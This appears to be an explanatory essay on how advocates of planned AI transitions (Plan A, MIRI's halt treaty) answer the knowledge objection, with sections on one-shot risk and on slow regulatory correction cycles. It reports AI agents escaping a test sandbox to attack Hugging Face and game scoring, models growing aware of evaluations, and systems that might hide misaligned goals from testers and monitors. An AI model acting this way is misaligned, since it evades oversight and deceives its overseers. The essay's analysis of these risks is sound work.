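# How advocates of planned AI transitions answer the knowledge problem

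## What the knowledge objection says and which plans it targets

The knowledge objection is an argument against detailed plans for the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. Its proponents say such plans fail because no planner has the knowledge required. They argue that some of this knowledge is scattered across society, some cannot be put into words, and some has not yet been discovered. Economists and political theorists developed the argument in the twentieth century against central economic planning and other schemes for remaking society. Critics now direct it at proposals to slow or stop the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every kind of intellectual work. The dispute is between planners, who defend such proposals but need not favour a planned economy, and decentralists, who would leave the AI transition mainly to dispersed actors and gradual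 adjustment.

### Designed endgames

A designed endgame is a plan that names in advance the state in which risk from advanced AI is under control and the steps that lead there. Convergence Analysis, a research group, uses "endgame" for a state in which existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) stays negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. The group wants such a state, and not just permanent risk management, because any constant risk above zero makes disaster nearly certain in the end. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent every year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving one century and about a 5 percent chance of surviving three.

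That arithmetic assumes that the yearly risk does not fall. If societies learn as they go and cut a 1 percent risk by a tenth every year, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 90 percent. Much of the disagreement between planners and decentralists is about whether the risk from AI would fall in this way.

The most detailed designed endgame so far is Plan A, which six authors set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, both governments can check where the chips are and what data centres do with them, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side also keeps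 the ability to knock out the other's AI computing, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Development continues until AI systems match the best human experts, then pauses. People would still live through drastic change despite the slowdown. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it.

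A full halt would go further. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

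The AI Futures Project calls this kind of policy Plan S, for "shut it all down". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the group sympathises with Plan S but expects such an agreement to be unstable and to struggle to win support. Nate Soares of MIRI takes the opposite view. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written, because people who use AI systems to help solve the safety problem would probably converge on wrong answers and proceed anyway.

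The two plans are not equally open to the knowledge objection. Plan A relies on judgements about how fast to let capabilities grow, how to share the gains and how a decade of negotiated slowdown would go. A halt requires far fewer such judgements at the start, though whoever ends it must know when development has become safe.

### Four sources of the objection

Friedrich Hayek gave the argument its best-known form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which he wrote against socialist economists. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* recounts that Abba Lerner and Oskar Lange had proposed that a central planner could set prices and so match or improve on the results of a market. Hayek answered with the example of tin. Suppose that a source of tin fails, or that someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either event raises the price, so manufacturers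 far away use less tin without having to learn which event took place. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so the users of those substitutes economise too. Nobody in this chain surveys the whole market, yet the adjustments fit together. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes Hayek's price mechanism as producing dynamic summaries of an economy too complex for anyone to take in.

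The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* criticizes Lange and his successors for reading the tin case as a point about slow communication, which faster computers would fix. It distinguishes several kinds of knowledge that Hayek and his followers had in mind. Some knowledge is merely scattered, such as a farmer's knowledge of which corner of a field drains badly. Some is tacit, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. And some does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. No survey could have measured demand for the Walkman beforehand, because the product helped to create it. Boboc's *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* argues that replacing the market therefore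 also destroys the process that generates the data planners need.

Some of these kinds of knowledge are easier for a planner to obtain than others. Sensors and reporting duties can gather part of the scattered knowledge. Machines have acquired some tacit knowledge. Cars now drive themselves, for example, although Polanyi thought that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill. Knowledge that does not yet exist is the hardest to obtain and matters most for AI, since nobody can now know which safety methods will work on systems that have not been built.

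Karl Popper drew on the philosophy of science in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) to contrast utopian and piecemeal social engineering. The utopian engineer first decides what the ideal society looks like and then chooses the means of getting there. The piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and fights them one by one. Unemployment insurance was among Popper's examples of piecemeal work. If a new insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited, officials can trace it to the scheme, and parliament can amend the law. When reformers rebuild a whole society, so much changes at once that no one can tell which measure produced which result. Popper also warned of a political danger in reconstructions that take decades. They inconvenience many people, so their leaders learn to ignore complaints, including the reasonable ones that would have told them about their mistakes.

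Popper's test for whether a reform is utopian is whether those in charge can still find out that they were wrong and turn back. *The Poverty of Historicism* allows that even a constitutional reform can be piecemeal, so a treaty between the great powers is not utopian merely because it covers the world. A halt also partly resembles piecemeal reform, since its supporters want to prevent a particular evil and offer no picture of the ideal society.

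The political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote about the daily work of government offices rather than grand reform. His article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) begins with an official who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, list every possible policy, and work out which one achieves the most. Lindblom thought that nobody has the information or the intellectual capacity for this, and that officials who claim to follow the method actually compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose, watch what happens, and choose again. He called this muddling through. Because it proceeds by small changes without an agreed final goal, people who disagree about ultimate aims can still agree on the next step, an advantage that a designed endgame lacks.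 Lindblom pointed to American liberals and conservatives who both backed an extension of old-age insurance for different ideological reasons.

James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist, supplied the case histories. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he asked why well-meant state schemes had ended in disaster, and found four conditions that the worst cases shared:

- The state had made nature and society legible, that is, simple enough to map, count and administer from a distance.
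- Its leaders held what Scott called a high-modernist ideology, an extreme confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
- The state was authoritarian, willing and able to force the design on people.
- Civil society was too weak to resist.

Tanzania's villagisation campaign is one of Scott's main examples. Between 1973 and 1976 the government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from land whose soils and seasons they knew. Farmers could no longer use their practical local knowledge, which he called *metis*. Harvests fell in years that also had drought, and the country had to import large amounts of food.

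Scott's list only partly supports critics of Plan A. A register of chips and audits of data centres do make an industry legible, and a ten-year scenario shows a good deal of confidence in design. But Scott thought that a catastrophe required the other two conditions as well. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that Plan A treats the United States as a single executive machine, when Congress, the courts, the states and private owners could all obstruct it. He means this as a reason to doubt that the plan could start, but it is equally a reason to doubt that an American government could impose a bad plan in the way Tanzania's did. That doubt applies less to China, where Friedman warns that AI could further concentrate power in the party-state.

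### The argument in numbered steps

Taken together, the four authors supply the parts of a single argument:

1. The success of an AI transition depends on knowledge that no planner holds.
2. That knowledge appears only through trials and the correction of errors.
3. A designed endgame replaces those trials with steps fixed in advance.
4. A designed endgame will therefore fail or do harm.

Hayek is the main authority for the first premise. Hayek's account of competition, Popper's of experiment and Lindblom's of administration all support the second. The third is a claim about particular plans, so a critic has to establish it separately for each one. It is clearly true of a blueprint, a plan whose steps are not meant to change with the evidence, but much less clearly true of a plan that allows for revision.

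Even if all three premises hold, decentralists claim more than the argument supports. It gives a reason to reject the plan but doesn't show that a society without one will do better. To show that, decentralists must also assume that enough people and institutions will survive the trials to learn from the errors. Hayek's tin users and Lindblom's official could take this for granted, because people can guess again after a wrong guess about tin or inflation.

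### Krier's criticism of Plan A

The fullest recent application of the argument came in July 2026 from Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. Writing in a personal capacity, he had already sketched an alternative in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which looked to decentralisation and coordination as the basis for living alongside artificial general intelligence. He raised nine objections to Plan A, which the AI Futures Project quotes at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Several concern other matters, such as growth forecasts, Chinese politics and the abuse of state power, but three make the knowledge objection.

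Krier objected first to the proposal's form, saying he is "not a fan of the notion of a big ex ante 'plan'". He observed that governments usually draft strategies that keep many options open, whereas Plan A resembles a step-by-step guide reasoned from first principles. Such a guide may suit a very narrow question, but applied to the whole economy and AI together, it looked to him like the worst kind of central planning, with a small elite deciding which lines of research to allow and how much computing power and robotics the world may have. He complained that this version "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for the uncomfortable trial and error that real life requires, though he did not object to preparation as such.

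Krier argued instead that muddling through by trial and error, as societies have always done, is still the best approach except for "a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity", which do warrant precautionary measures. He also found it unimaginative to picture a superintelligence that cures cancer while governance is still top-down. He would look to competing and overlapping institutions that make a single global regime less necessary.

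Krier's last objection was that people come to understand a technology by developing it, and that researchers cannot neatly separate work on safety from work on capability. He argued that if the world had paused at GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model from 2019, it would now be far worse off, because researchers learned most of what they know about these systems from later ones. The example is a stronger argument against an early halt than against Plan A, which replies that scaling should continue until systems are close to the most capable that humans can still control.

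By making an exception for biosecurity, Krier grants that trial and error is the wrong method for some risks, but he gives no rule for recognising them. He doesn't extend the exception to superintelligence because of a separate judgement, his seventh objection, that it is far more likely that superintelligence will not arrive as a "sudden uncontrollable discontinuous leap". A reader who shares this forecast about a technology nobody has built will find the case for muddling through strong, but one who expects a sudden loss of control can accept everything Krier says about planning and still group superintelligence with engineered pandemics.

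Whether Plan A replaces trials is also in dispute. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan buys ten extra years for experiment. A revised version, posted two days later, softened the tone and withdrew two charges of misrepresentation, one of them about the remark on elites. A reader commenting on that version called the argument about extra years tendentious, because the plan commits governments to strong policies from the outset and hardly anyone would describe blocking progress in other technologies as friendly to trial and error. The same reader granted that AI development may be outrunning the policy cycle. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a member of the Plan A team conceded that beyond research transparency and the threat to computing hardware, nations would "just have to muddle through". The two sides are closer on method than their labels suggest,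 but they differ over how much to settle before the trials begin.

Planners have seven main replies, each aimed at a different point in the argument.

| Reply | What planners claim | What they deny |
|---|---|---|
| No second trial | The first full failure leaves nobody able to correct it | Premise 2: trials cannot supply this knowledge |
| No time | AI advances faster than institutions learn | Premise 2: trials supply the knowledge too late |
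| No precedent | Inherited institutions grew out of different threats | Premise 2: past trials hold no lesson for this case |
| Wrong diagnosis | Companies know the danger but do not bear its full cost | Premise 1: the obstacle is incentives |
| Little knowledge needed | Preventing one outcome takes far less than running an economy | Premise 1: planners can know enough |
| Trials kept inside the plan | A plan can set out how evidence will change it | Premise 3: the plan does not replace trials |
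| The same burden on the other side | Going without a plan is also a bet on things nobody knows | The step from 4 to a preference for muddling through |

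## Errors that cannot be survived: why trial and error may not work

The planners' first reply to the knowledge objection is that advanced AI may not allow a second trial. Losing control of a superintelligence may be a one-shot risk, meaning that its first full occurrence would leave nobody able to correct the error. The argument has four steps:

1. Trial and error yields knowledge only when somebody survives the error, notices it and can try again.
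2. If people lose control of a superintelligence, they will not be able to try again.
3. Trials can therefore teach people how to keep control only if smaller failures come first and carry the same lesson.
4. Nobody can count on smaller failures to do so.

Most of the dispute is about step 4, though some critics also reject step 2.

### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that accelerating technology, including nanotechnology and machine intelligence, might be bringing humanity into a critical phase. He concluded that people could not manage existential risks by waiting for the damage and learning from it.

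People learn from most fatal accidents. When a pilot dies in a crash, investigators examine the wreckage and airlines change their procedures. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no investigators, or none with the power to change anything.

The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), doubted that humanity faces any such catastrophe. He thought people lacked the power to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone, and were resilient enough to recover from the errors of normal scientific advance. In another IEET essay he argued that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than to kill everybody. This is a better answer to fears of extinction than to fears of losing control. If AI systems ran the factories, the armies and the data centres, billions of people could survive without getting a second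 attempt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied the argument to AI in detail in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal. He wrote of a "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He thought ordinary human science could solve the problem of getting those goals right in a hundred years with unlimited retries.

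One of his examples comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Researchers then found that a far simpler rule, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. A textbook from the future would contain many such simple and reliable solutions for AI safety. Nobody has that textbook, so the first critical try will rely on inferior methods, as early neural networks did with sigmoids.

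Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares has compared building a safe AI to building a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they may be unable to repair a fault that appears only after launch.

Yudkowsky's sigmoid example is close to Hayek's position, since both hold that the most important knowledge does not exist until people have tried things out. Hayek's followers infer that people should keep trying, whereas Yudkowsky infers that people should not attempt anything if they could not survive getting it wrong. Neither inference gives the planner any special knowledge. On its own, the one-shot argument is therefore a reason not to build superintelligence, and it supports a halt such as Plan S more directly than a detailed route to superintelligence such as Plan A.

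### How many warnings to expect

Step 4 depends on how often serious failures are fatal. Suppose each serious failure of an advanced AI system has a probability *f* of being fatal, meaning that nobody can recover from it. If *f* is constant and the failures are independent, the chance that the first five are all survivable is (1 − *f*)^5, and the average number of survivable failures before a fatal one is (1 − *f*)/*f*.

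| *f* | Chance of five survivable warnings before a fatal failure | Average number of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 99 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1 |

Muddling through looks sensible at the top of the table, where society will probably have dozens of chances to improve its methods, but at the bottom society will probably have one chance or none.

In reality *f*, the chance that a failure is fatal, would change over time, and the two sides disagree about the direction. Decentralists expect it to fall as people learn from failures. If *f* started at 0.5 and halved after each failure, a society would have about a 30 percent chance of surviving its first five failures, compared with 3 percent if *f* stayed at 0.5. Planners point out that later failures would happen in more capable systems, which could raise *f*. If *f* started at 0.1 and rose by 0.1 after each failure, the chance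 of surviving five would be 15 percent, compared with 59 percent if *f* stayed at 0.1.

Nobody has measured *f*. For earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, scientists can use the geological record to show that extinction within a century is very unlikely. Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk*, observes that humanity has no comparable record of surviving the dangers it creates itself.

Critics look instead at the record of people who predicted disaster. The 2023 Reason magazine article *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls that Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the twentieth century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich's forecast failed, and failures like his are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that *f* is high. Russell's case is less clear, because he gave humanity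 a one in four chance of survival. Humanity's survival counts against his estimate only as much as two heads in a row count against a coin being fair.

### The case for learning by feedback

Decentralists respond to step 4 that they expect dangerous capabilities to arrive gradually. Weak systems would then misbehave before strong ones exist, the damage would stay small, and developers would correct each fault before building the next system.

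In a February 2023 passage quoted by Reason magazine, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had to keep learning by deploying less powerful versions of the technology, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the same magazine that future systems may fail in new ways and need new controls, but that it makes little sense to design those controls before anyone knows much about the failures. Altman concedes that one-shot scenarios are possible, since he proposes only to make them rarer.

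Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave a fuller version of the argument later in 2023. Engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so she saw feedback as the core of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers observe how a system behaves and correct it. If progress is gradual, each new system is only modestly stronger than the one before, and researchers can use older, tested systems to help correct it.

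Belrose thought this works better for neural networks than for children or pets, because researchers can read and alter every connection inside a network. The standard training method calculates how to change each connection to improve the system's score on whatever its developers measure. She inferred that a system could hardly hide a murderous plan from this process, because the plan would not raise the score and training would tend to remove it.

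She agreed with Yudkowsky that a sudden leap in capability would be very dangerous, and attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to it. But she thought a pause would make such a leap more likely. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on systems they already controlled fairly well. She argued that the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 had been similar, and that safety researchers had spent them on theories that later proved mostly irrelevant. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, then after a ten-year pause developers would have chips 16 times better for the same price, and could start using them all at once.

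Her warning about chips applies to pauses that don't cover hardware, but Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty both do. Her claim about training has a more serious gap. Training changes a system according to its measured behaviour, so it removes a hidden aim only if the aim makes that behaviour worse or uses capacity the system needs for its tasks. If a system behaves well whenever anyone is measuring, training may have nothing to correct.

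Krier makes the current version of the argument, objecting that people learn about a technology by developing it ("learning happens endogenously"). *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that the remedy for poor understanding is to keep studying the systems, "not preventing their existence and reasoning about them in the abstract". He also questions whether a superintelligence must be a single entity with its own drives. If he is right, there may never be a moment when control passes to a machine, however capable AI becomes.

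The AI Futures Project replies that it too expects a smooth acceleration, over months or years, as AI systems take over AI research, rather than a discontinuous leap. Smooth progress can still leave little time to correct errors. If capability doubled every month, for example, and researchers needed six months to understand a fault, the newest system would by then be 64 times more capable than the one they had studied.

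The number of years available to work on systems near human level therefore matters more than whether AI capabilities jump. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that presents MIRI's case, estimated that three years of such work would make an AI takeover look a third as likely. Someone who began by putting the risk at 90 percent would still put it at 30 percent.

### Failures that stay hidden

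Gradual progress helps only if the failures are visible. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the worst failures may become obvious only after it is too late. Suppose training has given a very capable system goals its developers did not intend. If the system understands its own situation, it may conceal those goals until it no longer has to, and its test results would look good until then. Kokotajlo concluded that developers cannot simply test for a large class of catastrophic errors.

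Testing can also miss a failure when the system is not concealing anything. Yudkowsky argues that powerful systems in dangerous fields will inevitably meet problems unlike those in their training. No one can realistically test how a system would command an army, so a system that was honest in every conversation with its testers may still act unpredictably when it commands one.

New methods can also make old tests irrelevant. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers find a promising way to build systems that keep learning after release, but the existing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) depend on studying a model before release. Years of survivable failures in the old kind of system might then reveal little about the new kind.

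Hidden failures weaken the feedback argument, but they are also a problem for planners. If a system that behaves well may be concealing its faults, it is unclear what evidence could show that it is safe. To look beyond behaviour, Kokotajlo wants researchers to study what happens inside the systems, keep models reasoning in readable text, and have AI systems from different companies monitor one another while other systems try to defeat the monitors. Researchers can develop these methods only by working with capable models. Kokotajlo and Krier agree on this, but they disagree about how far AI should advance before the methods are reliable.

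Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions. The best example of a survivable warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly closed environment during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Early accounts, including the one in the 80,000 Hours interview, had described an attempt to steal the answers.

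For a decentralist, this is how learning should work. The failure was serious, outsiders noticed it, and the developer could respond, as OpenAI did by temporarily pausing some training. Kokotajlo is less reassured, because smaller warnings had not prevented the incident. Over the previous year or two, AI systems had disobeyed instructions, cheated on tasks and broken into computers on request, and this incident combined all three. He also expects later failures to be more ambitious, because future systems will pursue goals such as annual profits or victory in a war instead of a score on a short test.

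The incident shows that some serious failures happen while people can still correct them. It is weak evidence about *f*, because even if half of all serious failures were fatal, the first would be survivable half the time. The incident was also unusually easy to notice. Hugging Face could tell that an AI was responsible partly from the speed of the attack and partly from its odd target, which was cybersecurity data instead of money.

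In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. A model that can recognise a test could behave better there than elsewhere, so the result is a reason to trust tests less. It does not show that models are deceiving testers or hiding dangerous goals, and the researchers were able to detect the increase.

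Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues provided evidence in favor of trial and error in August 2026. Their automated researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If such systems become reliable, developers could correct faults much faster than Belrose imagined in 2023. But someone has to identify a failure before it can be targeted, so mitigating known failures does not show how many unknown ones remain.

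### The one-shot problem inside Plan A

The argument also applies to the planners' own proposal, Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the planners think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it forever. In Plan A's scenario, people eventually hand control of AI development to AI systems. That first handover happens only once, and a decade of experiments with human-level systems does not test it.

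*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a handover in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage dangers from outside and make the strategic decisions. For this to go well, the first systems must be trustworthy and competent enough to make each new generation more so. Otherwise, a slight flaw could grow from one generation to the next after people had lost the ability to correct it. The roadmap addresses a situation in which a company leads its rivals by a year at most. That situation is harder than Plan A's, but the handover in Plan A has to meet the same condition.

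Planners reply that Plan A lets people choose when to take the risk. "We're not forced to hand off to superintelligence," Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, because governments could extend the pause for as long as the safety problem remained unsolved. They would also prepare in stages:

- Developers first build strong controls around AI systems that may be untrustworthy.
- They then experiment until they have systems as able as the best human experts and honest in every situation anyone has tested.
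- Vast numbers of these systems work on safety research.
- The handover follows only if that research produces much stronger guarantees, perhaps including mathematical proof.

The stages would make the final step smaller. People can still study and correct an honest system at the level of a human expert, and it could help them examine its successor. Kokotajlo admits that honesty in tested situations doesn't guarantee honesty in new ones, and that a robust solution may not exist, though he thinks it probably does. Another member of the team, writing for the AI Futures Project, agrees that it may be very difficult to make AI systems philosophically competent enough for the handover, and wishes the team had thought about this more carefully.

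The freedom to wait helps only if people can tell that they should wait. Kokotajlo himself says that a system can look safe without being safe. MIRI's researchers expect decision makers to be misled even earlier and approve expert-level systems that only appear to be aligned.

People might also cross the threshold without deciding to. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that companies will probably not plan a handover, and that humans will gradually lose control as they become too slow to follow the work. Plan A's limits on research are meant to prevent this. One commenter on Zvi's post doubted that they could, expecting millions of systems working at the level of top experts to produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040.

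Waiting also depends on the agreement's survival. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a full halt partly because a new president might abandon any international deal, and an indefinite extension of Plan A would face the same danger. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if the deal collapsed, a new race would go faster than the one the deal had prevented, because the world would have built up far more computing power in the meantime. One estimate in the discussion there is that it would go 25 times faster after a collapse in 2033 and about 600 times faster after one in 2040, which would compress a year of progress into two weeks or less than a day, respectively. Other participants dispute these figures.

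The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would eliminate the capacity built since the deal began and return both sides roughly to their starting positions. But *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that nobody can erase a discovered algorithm from people's memories, so the plan also limits research on algorithms.

Planners do not claim to have removed the one-shot risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, and likens this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still defends the plan because he expects that, without a deal, developers would hand over control anyway, after a few months of preparation instead of ten years. Anyone who shares that expectation has good reason to prefer the plan, but Krier does not share it. From his point of view, the plan could create a handover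 that he considers avoidable.

The AI Futures Project has explored these possibilities in about 100 role-playing exercises, roughly ten of which began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Those ten or so ended much better on average, although the plan's designers also designed the exercises. About two of them failed in a way Belrose might have predicted. Governments restricted computing power without requiring companies to open up their research, so few people could work with advanced systems and safety research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over.

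## Whether institutions would have time to learn

In their second reply, the planners accept that people may survive their errors and understand them, but argue that the correction would come too late. Suppose criminals use AI agents to empty bank accounts. The losses are bad but bearable. Victims complain, investigators work out how the agents got in, and parliament requires banks to install a defence. But if the criminals have more capable agents by the time the law takes effect, the defence may fail and the investigators will have to start again. This could keep happening, so that society learns from past attacks but never catches up with the criminals.

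### The length of a correction cycle

A correction cycle is the process of noticing a harm, agreeing on its cause, making a rule and enforcing it. If a cycle takes *c* months and the relevant capability doubles every *d* months, the rule first applies to systems 2^(*c*/*d*) times as capable as those that prompted it. For a two-year cycle, that factor is 64 if capability doubles every four months and 2 if it doubles every two years.

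| Length of cycle | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | 2 times |
| 5 years | about 33,000 times | about 380 times | about 6 times |

The figure of 33,000 depends on AI keeping up a very fast pace for five years, which nobody can guarantee. But five years is a realistic length for a cycle. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Legislators wrote most of those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They agreed on the Act in December 2023, it came into force in August 2024, and developers of new general-purpose models had to comply with the rules from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce these rules with fines until August 2026,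 more than five years after its proposal, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, and the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Act is an imperfect example, because the Commission was trying to prevent harms as well as respond to them, and because legislators chose to give companies long transition periods. A late rule can also still work. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, makes sense even for a model 100 times as capable as those its drafters knew. Numerical thresholds become outdated faster. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but it lets the Commission change that number without a new law. The calculation therefore gives how far AI advances during a cycle, but not how much harm the delay does, which depends on the rule.

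### A few months or ten years

Planners apply the argument to safety research as well as to law. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* claims that without the plan's ten extra years, developers would get "a few months at most" to try out ways of aligning AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that researchers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. The safety measures themselves may also take time.

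He is not sure that even a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He hopes that trustworthy AI researchers, perhaps a billion of them working at 100 times human speed, could finish it in a few years. Plan A's decade is therefore long enough only if AI speeds up the correction of errors too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the fullest statement of this concern as it applies to governments. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text. He fears that the world could go from basic normality to control by a superintelligence within a year or two, and thinks that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond in that time. He also rejects the advice to react to problems as they come up because, he argues, regulators must know what they are aiming for. That reason does not depend on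 time, and Lindblom would have disputed it, since he thought people could agree on a next step without agreeing on a goal.

Plan A would also have limited time. Alexander thinks the US-China deal might not last more than a decade or two, and that a government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips could use them to reach an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at a runaway pace) in somewhat more than ten years. Ten years is enough time for five two-year correction cycles, but for fewer than two cycles as long as the AI Act's.

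### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR first estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the organisation's early 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Others estimated a doubling time of about four months from the same data. The commentary forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, took up a large share of spending on computing power.

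Progress did not slow at first. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits an earlier guess that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. A month after that guess, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By then METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June it said its newest figures were not robust. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress as both rapid and increasingly hard to measure.

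The strongest recent evidence for the planners is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

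If AI is speeding up AI research, institutions will fall further behind with each cycle. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a two-year cycle, the new rule would apply to systems 512 times as capable as those at the start (nine doublings), instead of 64 times.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, but the published version omits its specific evidence on this point. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, by contrast, attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

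The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts within a week. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Such a researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

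Other evidence points to a slower pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The panel answered before METR's visit to Anthropic and was judging a more demanding milestone, an AI better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, differences of definition don't easily explain a gap of more than 20 years.

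In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks are misleading because their tasks are too tidy. Using data on real work inside AI companies, he finds that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

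That gap would give institutions less time than it seems to. At a doubling every four months, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months, less than one two-year cycle. Naam's more important claim is that between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly than forecasters predicted. If he is right, fewer doublings would occur in each correction cycle, whatever the starting level. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

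### From task length to harm

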